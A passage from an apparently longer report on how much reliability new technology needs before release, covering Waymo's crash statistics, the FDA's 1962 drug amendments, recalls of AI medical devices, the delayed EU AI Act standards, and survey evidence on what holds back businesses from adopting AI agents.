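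Another problem is that nobody could have enforced the 10% policy. Driverless Revolution's *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that someone credible has to recognise when the cars become safer than human drivers. Showing a 10% reduction in the death rate would take about four times the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated for a 20% reduction. A regulator could use injuries or minor crashes instead, but would then have to assume that deaths fall in proportion.

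Other critics object to judging the cars by total deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that fewer deaths overall may be unacceptable if more cyclists die. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, gives a more extreme example in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* He imagines that every American car becomes driverless and road deaths drop from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects that the public would be appalled, and with good reason.

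Koopman would have the cars meet several separate limits. They should do no more harm on average than human drivers, put no group at substantially greater risk, and obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to. These limits are stricter than the RAND policy, but Koopman agrees with Kalra and Groves that once a car meets them all, nobody should hold it back until it is perfect. The year before the forecast, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had also raised the concern that under the average-driver standard, manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the rules require.

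Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a robotics company developing driverless vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

### Waymo's record

Kalra and Groves found that waiting to release driverless cars would lead to few or no additional deaths only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they thought implausible. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project in 2009, has come closer to improving this way than they expected.

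Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,024 crashes that injured someone. Its own cars were in about 183, or 82% fewer. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, it estimates about 58 for human drivers, compared with 3 for its own cars, or 95% fewer.

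The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, reached a similar conclusion from an earlier, smaller dataset. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%.

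Americans drive 50 million miles about every eight minutes, so Waymo's cars became much safer than the average driver without coming close to widespread use. Waiting may still have done harm, because the company took 11 years to open its service to the public and nobody knows whether it could safely have done so sooner.

Waymo's cars also seem to have kept improving after release. In their first 71.1 million miles, they were in 34 crashes that set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. Waymo's later totals imply a rate of about 0.23 over the next 200 million miles. This fits the assumption that cars improve through use, but better sensors, more simulation or easier streets could also have lowered the rate. Waymo pools the results from all its software versions, so its published totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

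### How the comparison with human drivers works

Until the rules changed in 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact to federal regulators, while people don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Comparing Waymo's crash reports directly with police records would therefore make its cars look far more dangerous than they are.

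Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. This correction only modestly increases the estimated reduction in injury crashes, from about 74% to 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, where its advantage is largest.

For *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the insurance institute's figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and removed about a quarter, including those in which the car had only run over debris or a human had been driving. For the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and judged this at least possible for 22%. These judgments are subjective, and the researchers say that reading every report will become unworkable as the fleets grow.

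Both comparisons count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo adds only one to Waymo's. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's vehicle count with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

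The results for individual cities show how much the choice of human drivers matters:

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

Waymo's results for San Francisco are its best in one column but poor in the other. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the city, while Teoh and colleagues use an average for the whole urban area, including suburbs. Dense city streets have more crashes, so the wider average probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. The two studies also count different kinds of crash over different years. The insurance institute's Austin figure is weak evidence because it comes from a small sample.

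Koopman also objects that Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the human average includes old cars, teenagers and drunk drivers. Swiss Re and Waymo answered the objection about old cars in an insurance study. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models. The objection about drivers is harder to answer. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

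Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This can't explain much of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common.

### Deaths

RAND's test for road deaths requires 275 million miles of driving without a death. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but at least two people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo.

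Two crashes in 2025 each involved an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists one in San Francisco in January, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included the Waymo. The other was in Tempe, Arizona, in September. According to the crash report held by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the Waymo was slowing to turn and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away.

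Neither Waymo seems to have caused the crash. The deaths still belong in this comparison, because the human death rate also includes crashes where a driver was not at fault. With two deaths, the RAND test would require about 578 million miles, more than twice what Waymo has driven.

At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo had two, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer 43% of the time. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo has changed its software many times over that distance.

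Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles. The three crashes in its category for serious injuries and deaths could include another fatal one, as could the cases for which it couldn't obtain a police report. Strong evidence shows that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. They probably kill fewer people too, since they have so few serious crashes, but the data on deaths alone aren't yet enough to show it.

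No company could gather this much evidence before releasing its cars. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept this. They suggest that a company could release its cars with less statistical proof if it had tested as much as practicable, had sound engineering and a good safety culture, and committed to strict monitoring of the cars in use. This could allow earlier release than a traditional approach, but it relies on the company to act on any problems the monitoring reveals.

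### What happened after early failures

Two other companies had serious crashes while their fleets were still small. Teoh and colleagues say that these crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

| | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 18 March 2018, Tempe | 2 October 2023, San Francisco |
| Halt | All road tests stopped at once | California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October; Cruise stopped driverless trips everywhere two days later |
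| Return to the road | Supervised tests on 20 December 2018, after nine months | Supervised tests in May 2024, after more than six months |
| Driverless passenger service | Never started | Never resumed |
| End of the programme | Uber sold it in December 2020 | General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024 |

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The employee who was supposed to be watching the road had been looking at a phone. The crash is therefore evidence about how Uber ran its tests, rather than evidence that a release threshold was too low.

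In the Cruise crash, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise's suspension might have been shorter if the company had responded more openly.

The insurance institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise hadn't released its mileage. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these data whether Cruise had released a car more dangerous than a human driver or a reasonably safe one that had a terrible crash.

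The backlash did much more damage to the companies than to the technology. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, the year after Cruise's cars left the city's streets. People remain wary in surveys. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites one in which only 13% of American motorists said they would trust a self-driving car and 60% were afraid of them. But a taxi service can grow substantially even if only a minority of people are willing to try it. So far, the record supports Kalra and Groves's assumption about the industry as a whole, though a company that releases too early may lose everything.

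Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in 2019 that the company would have a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026. Teoh and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that companies other than Waymo released little or no mileage data. Without such data, nobody outside Tesla can make the comparison that Waymo's figures allow.

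There are too few driverless car companies to separate the effect of caution from the effects of funding, engineering and luck. Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and it still carries passengers, while Cruise expanded quickly and has shut down. But Waymo also started early and had Google's money. Argo AI, a developer that Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022 without any comparable crash, because its owners no longer wanted to fund it. Still, these cases show that an early release doesn't guarantee early widespread use.

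### The legal standards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which driverless cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and should make the roads safer overall. The cars therefore have to match a crash rate lower than the human average, which includes crashes by drunk drivers. But nobody can say how much lower, for the same reason that Waymo can't compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers.

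One way around this problem is to examine individual situations and ask what a careful driver would have done. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

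US federal law has no comparable threshold for how well a car must drive itself. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Koopman points out that under this system, a car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason would still count as safe enough. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive.

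States can be stricter. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the department also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. A widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic there. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near the construction site. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

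Waymo's good crash record was little evidence of safety on freeways, because its published comparison covers only ordinary streets. Freeways were a new environment for the cars, and they kept making the same kind of mistake there. Koopman calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot" and thinks it can make a car unacceptable even if the car is safer than a human driver on average.

According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. The California order let Waymo keep operating on other streets, so it lost only part of its business while it worked on the fault. Cruise, by contrast, had lost permission to run driverless cars anywhere in the state.

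## Approval rules for medicines, medical devices and high-risk AI in Europe

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts evidence that the drug is safe and that it works, whereas Waymo could carry passengers without a federal agency first approving how well its cars drove. In 1962, Congress added the requirement to show that a drug works, so economists can compare the years before and after to estimate the downsides of the stricter rule.

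### What a stricter drug law cost

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and could sell it unless the FDA objected within a set time. The 1962 amendments required well-controlled studies of whether the drug worked, gave the FDA power over tests on people, and removed the time limit. Congress passed them after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, but Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that about 20,000 Americans had received it as an experimental drug.

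Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate the number without the 1962 amendments, he measured how new drugs before 1962 had depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He projected this relationship forward, which gave about 41 new drugs a year, and attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the amendments.

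Patients could still have gained if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug would have fallen once they had some experience with it, but demand hardly fell. Evaluations by the American Medical Association were more favourable to the law. On Peltzman's deliberately harsh reading, 20% of the drugs introduced in 1960–62 were ineffective or poor value, against 10% of those from 1964–70. He thought this difference too uncertain to rely on, and the money wasted on such drugs was small either way.

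He estimated that by 1970 patients were losing $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because existing drugs had less competition. Patients saved at most $150 million by buying fewer ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was like a tax of 5–10% on all the medicines Americans bought.

These figures mostly leave out safety. In related work that Seidman describes, Peltzman weighed an occasional disaster like thalidomide against slower medical progress and still found the law too cautious. The FDA answered that it didn't know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs. More recently, Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, has added in Peltzman's favour that many people waiting for an approved drug use potentially unsafe or ineffective treatments that the FDA doesn't regulate. A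 strict rule can therefore expose some patients to more danger.

### How much of the decline the law caused

In 1973 the FDA told a Senate committee that only trivial new drugs had disappeared, since the number of important ones had stayed about the same for 22 years. This argument was weak because most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. New drugs' share of sales also fell, from 20% for those introduced in 1957–61 to 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71.

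A better objection came from Grabowski and colleagues, who pointed out that Peltzman's model included only the demand for drugs, so its estimate of the law's effect included the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide had probably made companies and doctors more cautious, whatever the law required, and better laboratory science had made safety tests more expensive.

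All of these should also have affected Britain, but it didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971, so Grabowski and colleagues used it as a comparison. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. After a fuller statistical analysis, they concluded that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was over a third of the total increase.

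Even this estimate may be too low. Britain began its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies developed drugs for the American market, so regulation may also explain part of the British decline. The law very likely reduced the number of new drugs by a lot, though by less than Peltzman claimed.

At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman, who wasn't a pharmacologist, mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but wouldn't defend them as examples. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the two countries and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the stricter approach. Both heart drugs suited some patients with asthma who couldn't take the American alternative. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it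 from general use in 1975. The American delay had kept a useful drug from patients but, by luck, had also protected them from its harmful effects.

### Slow reviews and strict standards

Some of the American delay had little to do with how much evidence the law required. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, because one official with the power to block them thought there were enough drugs already. The FDA then reorganised its reviews under the same legal standard, and by 1974 Wardell, previously one of its main critics, told Congress that the agency had "improved markedly".

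A delay caused by a high standard needs a different remedy from one caused by a slow or unclear procedure. If a drug needs another two years of trials, patients can get it sooner only if the regulator accepts weaker evidence. If the finished application waits two years for review, more reviewers or a deadline would help without requiring anyone to accept a riskier drug.

In practice the two kinds of delay are hard to separate. The FDA took about seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, but the applications had also grown. Seidman notes that one company submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968. A stricter standard gives reviewers more to read. Speeding up a review can also weaken the standard unofficially. A government investigation in 1977 found that FDA managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline reviewers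 who were adversarial towards drug companies.

The clearest evidence on procedure comes from a 1992 US law that set goals for how quickly the FDA should review applications and let it charge companies fees. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit on the harm, based on drugs submitted under the new system that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, was about 56,000 years of life lost. The lowest estimate of the gain is therefore about three times the upper limit on the loss.

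Unclear rules can also cause delay, because a company may have to negotiate each decision with the regulator, and they are harder to plan for than strict but clear ones. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that drug trials are so long and expensive that companies "just crave predictability" and therefore want the FDA to publish guidance.

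Regulators have a political reason to be slow. As with the refund agent, the people harmed by a wrong approval are easier to see than those harmed by a delay. An FDA commissioner said in 1974 that the agency could find no congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, but that the hearings about approvals were too many to count.

### A different error rate for each disease

A regulator can approve fewer useless drugs by rejecting more good ones, just as the retailer can with refund agents. The usual rule for drug trials allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated, for each disease, the chance that would do the least total harm. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

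The method applies the same idea as the retailer's cost formula to patients' health. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) shows the steps. They measured harm on a scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. An ineffective drug costs each patient *c₁* in side effects, which they put at 0.07 for every drug. Rejecting an effective drug costs each patient *c₂*, the severity of the disease with existing treatments:

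$$c_2=\frac{\text{deaths}+\text{years lived with disability}}{\text{deaths}+\text{number of people with the disease}}$$

If half of all candidate drugs work, the average harm per patient from wrong decisions is

$$\tfrac12\left(c_1\alpha+c_2\beta\right)$$

where α is the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work and β is the chance of rejecting one that does. The full calculation also counts harm during the trial. Patients in it may be taking a useless drug, and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. The method then chooses α and the size of the trial together. The 2015 version gave these results:

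| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Chance of rejecting an effective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1.2% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1.5% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2,414 |

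Suppose companies test 200 drugs for pancreatic cancer in trials of the size shown, and 100 of them work. Under the standard 2.5% rule, the regulator would approve two or three useless drugs and reject 19 good ones. Under the 27.9% rule, it would approve 28 useless drugs and reject one good one. Weighted by the harm to each patient, the errors under the 2.5% rule do almost five times as much damage. Patients with a disease this deadly lose little by trying a drug that fails, but they may lose their only chance if the regulator rejects one that works.

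The formula leaves out two drawbacks of the looser rule. More than a fifth of the approved drugs would be useless, so doctors would learn much less from an approval than they do now. The measure of harm also does not count the money that patients and insurers would spend on those drugs.

The figure of about 28% for pancreatic cancer assumes that half of all candidates work. If only one in ten did, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective treatment would drop to about 8.5% for a trial of the same size. That is still more than three times the standard limit, so it supports a looser rule. The exact number depends on the share of candidates that work, which regulators can only estimate. For diabetes and prostate cancer, the results indicate that the usual rule is already slightly too lenient.

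### Devices that resemble older ones

Most medical devices that use AI reach American patients with much less evidence than a drug needs. Nearly all of them go through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. For example, a company with software that flags possible strokes on brain scans can compare it with an earlier program that does the same. It may be able to use laboratory tests or old scans, without following any new patients.

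This saves time, but similarity to an older product is weak evidence about a program that learned its task from different data. The evidence is weaker still if the older product also reached the market because it was similar to another one.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls.

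Of the recalls, 43.4% came in the first year after clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure is a share of recalls, and several recalls can involve the same device. Only about 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall within a year of clearance.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. Among devices recalled at least once, the average number of recalls was 3.4 for those with no reported validation, 1.9 for those tested on existing patient data and 2.0 for those tested in trials on new patients. If this pattern holds, a fairly cheap test on existing data might prevent many of the problems that an expensive trial would.

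The study can't show that missing tests caused the recalls, because a company that skips clinical tests may also be careless about engineering. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Investors may have pushed those companies to launch early, or more hospitals may have used their products and noticed the faults. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department couldn't confirm the study's numbers.

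Recalls also miss some failures. Hospitals report a scanner that gives impossible readings, but they may never notice software that works as designed but doesn't help anyone.

Requiring a one-year trial for every AI device would have delayed all 950 to catch the roughly 3% that had a recall in their first year. That delay may be justified for a device that chooses a radiation dose, but probably not for one that only sharpens an image. For cases in between, Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA clear a device for a limited time and let the clearance lapse unless the company produces evidence that the device works. Patients could then use the device while the company gathers that evidence.

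### Updates without a new application

Companies want to keep improving their AI software after it is approved. If each significant change needs a new application, they may leave a known weakness unfixed to avoid the paperwork.

Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a device together with a plan for future changes, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. At the end of 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on what a plan should contain, as part of an effort to simplify the approval of AI devices. TechTarget describes the guidance as non-binding. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its original purpose.

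For the stroke software, the plan might allow the company to retrain the program on scans from more hospitals, provided that every new version finds at least 95% of strokes in a test set and loses no accuracy on any type of scanner. A version that failed to meet these conditions would not be released to hospitals. Adding tumour detection would require a new application, because it is a new use.

The plan removes a procedural delay without lowering the standard, since the FDA agrees the acceptance threshold before the company knows its results. It works less well if the company keeps reusing the same test set. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 of them on separate test sets, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Using one test set for all of them could be worse, because developers might gradually fit the software to it. A good plan therefore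 requires fresh scans and limits the number of attempts.

### A European rule without a standard

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of uses. Its high-risk category includes AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy level and how it was measured. The system must also cope with errors and faults, for instance by having a backup, and resist attempts to manipulate it. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's own biased outputs distort what it learns.

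Article 15 doesn't specify what level is appropriate. A single number would make little sense for both a lift and a program that sorts job applications, so the EU left the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. It may use another method, but then it has to justify that method and risk a regulator disagreeing.

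In 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. The committees missed that date. They work by consensus among many national delegations, and much of the subject was new. They also couldn't simply copy the existing international standards, which mostly deal with how a company manages risks to itself, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

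By the summer of 2026 the standards were still unfinished. So were the Commission's guidelines and the system for assessing whether products comply, according to the law firm Cobalt. The EU therefore changed the dates in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
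|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The unfinished standards delayed the rule, so a company can sell hiring software in Europe throughout the extra 16 months without meeting Article 15. In the United States, by contrast, a drug stays off the market until the FDA has decided whether to approve it. Other laws still apply to AI in Europe, including those on discrimination and medical devices, and National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause in AI regulation.

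Many companies welcomed the postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. They argued mainly that companies can't prepare for unfinished requirements. A small firm might pay for tests in 2026 and have to repeat them once the standard was finished, or it might keep a useful product off the market until it knew what the law required. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the new law's aims include reducing the regulatory burden and fixing acknowledged problems in carrying out the Act.

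Consumer and digital-rights groups objected that people would go longer without protection from systems that can already lose them a job or a loan. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, since they paid for work their competitors could put off. It permanently weakens the rule for some products, because more systems will be on the market before the duties begin, and the Act mostly exempts those systems unless their design later changes significantly.

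The companies were right that it would be unfair to punish a firm for failing to meet standards that don't exist yet. But this justifies delaying the rules until the standards are published, and the EU delayed them to fixed dates instead. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay will give the standards committee time to publish. If the committee is late again, companies will be in the same position in December 2027, with a precedent for requesting another delay.

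The EU could also have postponed only the duties that depend on the missing standards. A company that sells hiring software can measure how often its program rejects qualified applicants, and print the result in the instructions, without a standard. Employers couldn't reliably compare two companies' figures until a standard set the method, but they could avoid a company that had never measured its error rate.

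## What buyers require, and how staged release works

Even when a company can legally sell an AI agent, customers must decide whether to use it and how much to let it do. Spending extra months on reliability can lead to widespread use sooner only if customers are holding back because the agent is unreliable, rather than because they lack trained staff or worry about the law.

### What holds businesses back

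*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) concluded that reliability was the biggest challenge in developing agents. The researchers interviewed 20 teams that had an agent in production or in a pilot, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 respondents whose agents were also in production or in a pilot.

The ranking behind this conclusion is fairly weak evidence. When asked to rank five kinds of challenge, 38% of respondents put "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust. But only 29 people answered, so 38% is 11 people. The "core technical performance" category also includes speed and computing resources as well as reliability.

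The restrictions teams put on their agents are better evidence, because companies wouldn't make an agent less useful without a reason. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from health insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and identifies risks, in that order. Six teams let their agents read data but not change it. Just over half of the surveyed agents mainly served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they started with colleagues because mistakes there do less harm.

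Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers individual users. In December 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude interview 80,508 people and sort their worries into categories. Unreliability came up in 26.7% of interviews and jobs and the economy in 22.3%, with an average of 2.3 worries per person. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable AI themselves, yet lawyers were also the group most likely to say AI had helped them make better decisions. Everyone interviewed already used Claude, so people can evidently complain about unreliability and keep using the product, but the study can't be used to explain why other people don't use it.

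Other surveys rank different problems first. In *Reported challenges in adopting agentic AI, % of respondents*, 31% named a lack of talent, 29% difficulty connecting agents to existing systems, 26% security, reliability or hallucinations, and 24% regulation and privacy. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 32% of more than 1,300 professionals named quality as a top barrier, but LangChain sells tools for improving quality.

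*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that the share of large organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Large and small companies can mostly buy the same models, so the models' reliability can't fully explain the difference. About one respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. McKinsey's consultants, who sell advice about organisational change, think the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change.

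In Europe, unreliability isn't even among the eight reasons for not using AI that *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports from a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The survey results cover companies that had considered AI but weren't using it in 2025. About 70% lacked expertise and 54% were unsure of the legal consequences, according to AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. A company that feared wrong answers would have had to choose another reason, perhaps the legal consequences.

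None of these surveys can show what would happen if agents became more reliable. A company that says it lacks expertise might need fewer experts to supervise a more reliable agent, and one that blames unreliability might find another reason to wait once the agent improved. *Measuring Agents in Production* also focuses on agents that reached users, so it offers little evidence about what stopped the rest. A vendor could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning customers versions with different tested failure rates and recording how many let each version work unattended.

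Interviews at least show how the barriers connect. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry*. Recurring problems included agents that behave differently from run to run, no way to qualify them for use, and confidential data. A company that won't share its data with a vendor makes it harder for the vendor to test the agent on realistic work.

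Unreliability probably affects how much freedom buyers give an agent more than whether they buy one. According to Fortune (2025), only 6% of companies in one survey fully trusted agents with core processes, but 72% of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Many companies seem willing to use an agent they don't fully trust if they can restrict it.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

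Buyers have a direct reason to care about reliability, because the law can make them pay for an agent's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about the bereavement discount, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The total award was only about 812 Canadian dollars, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, a retailer that blamed its refund agent would probably lose too. Good test records might help the retailer prove it took reasonable care, unless they showed it knew about the fault.

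Companies normally insure against such claims, but in 2026 many couldn't be sure that their policies covered AI. Most insurers' policies didn't mention it, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this omission could lead to disputed claims. Other insurers were excluding AI outright. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November these exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients hadn't checked their cover.

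John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, says a broad AI exclusion in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects coverage disputes. For example, if a clerk approves a wrong refund that the agent drafted, the retailer and its insurer could disagree about whether AI caused the loss.

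Insurers could reward reliability by setting prices according to failure rate. If a retailer handles 120,000 requests a year and loses $500 per failure, an agent that fails on 0.1% of requests causes $60,000 of losses a year, and one that fails on 0.5% causes $300,000. An insurer that knew both rates would charge about $240,000 more to cover the worse agent, giving the retailer a strong reason to choose the better one. A blanket exclusion applies to both agents, so it leaves a careful retailer with the same uninsured risk of a rare, ruinous loss as a careless one. A small company might reasonably refuse to use either agent.

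Insurers and buyers both need figures they can trust. Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advises companies to require an independent assessment when they buy AI, without waiting for a law to mandate it (TechTarget, *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it*, 2026).

### Assistance and automation

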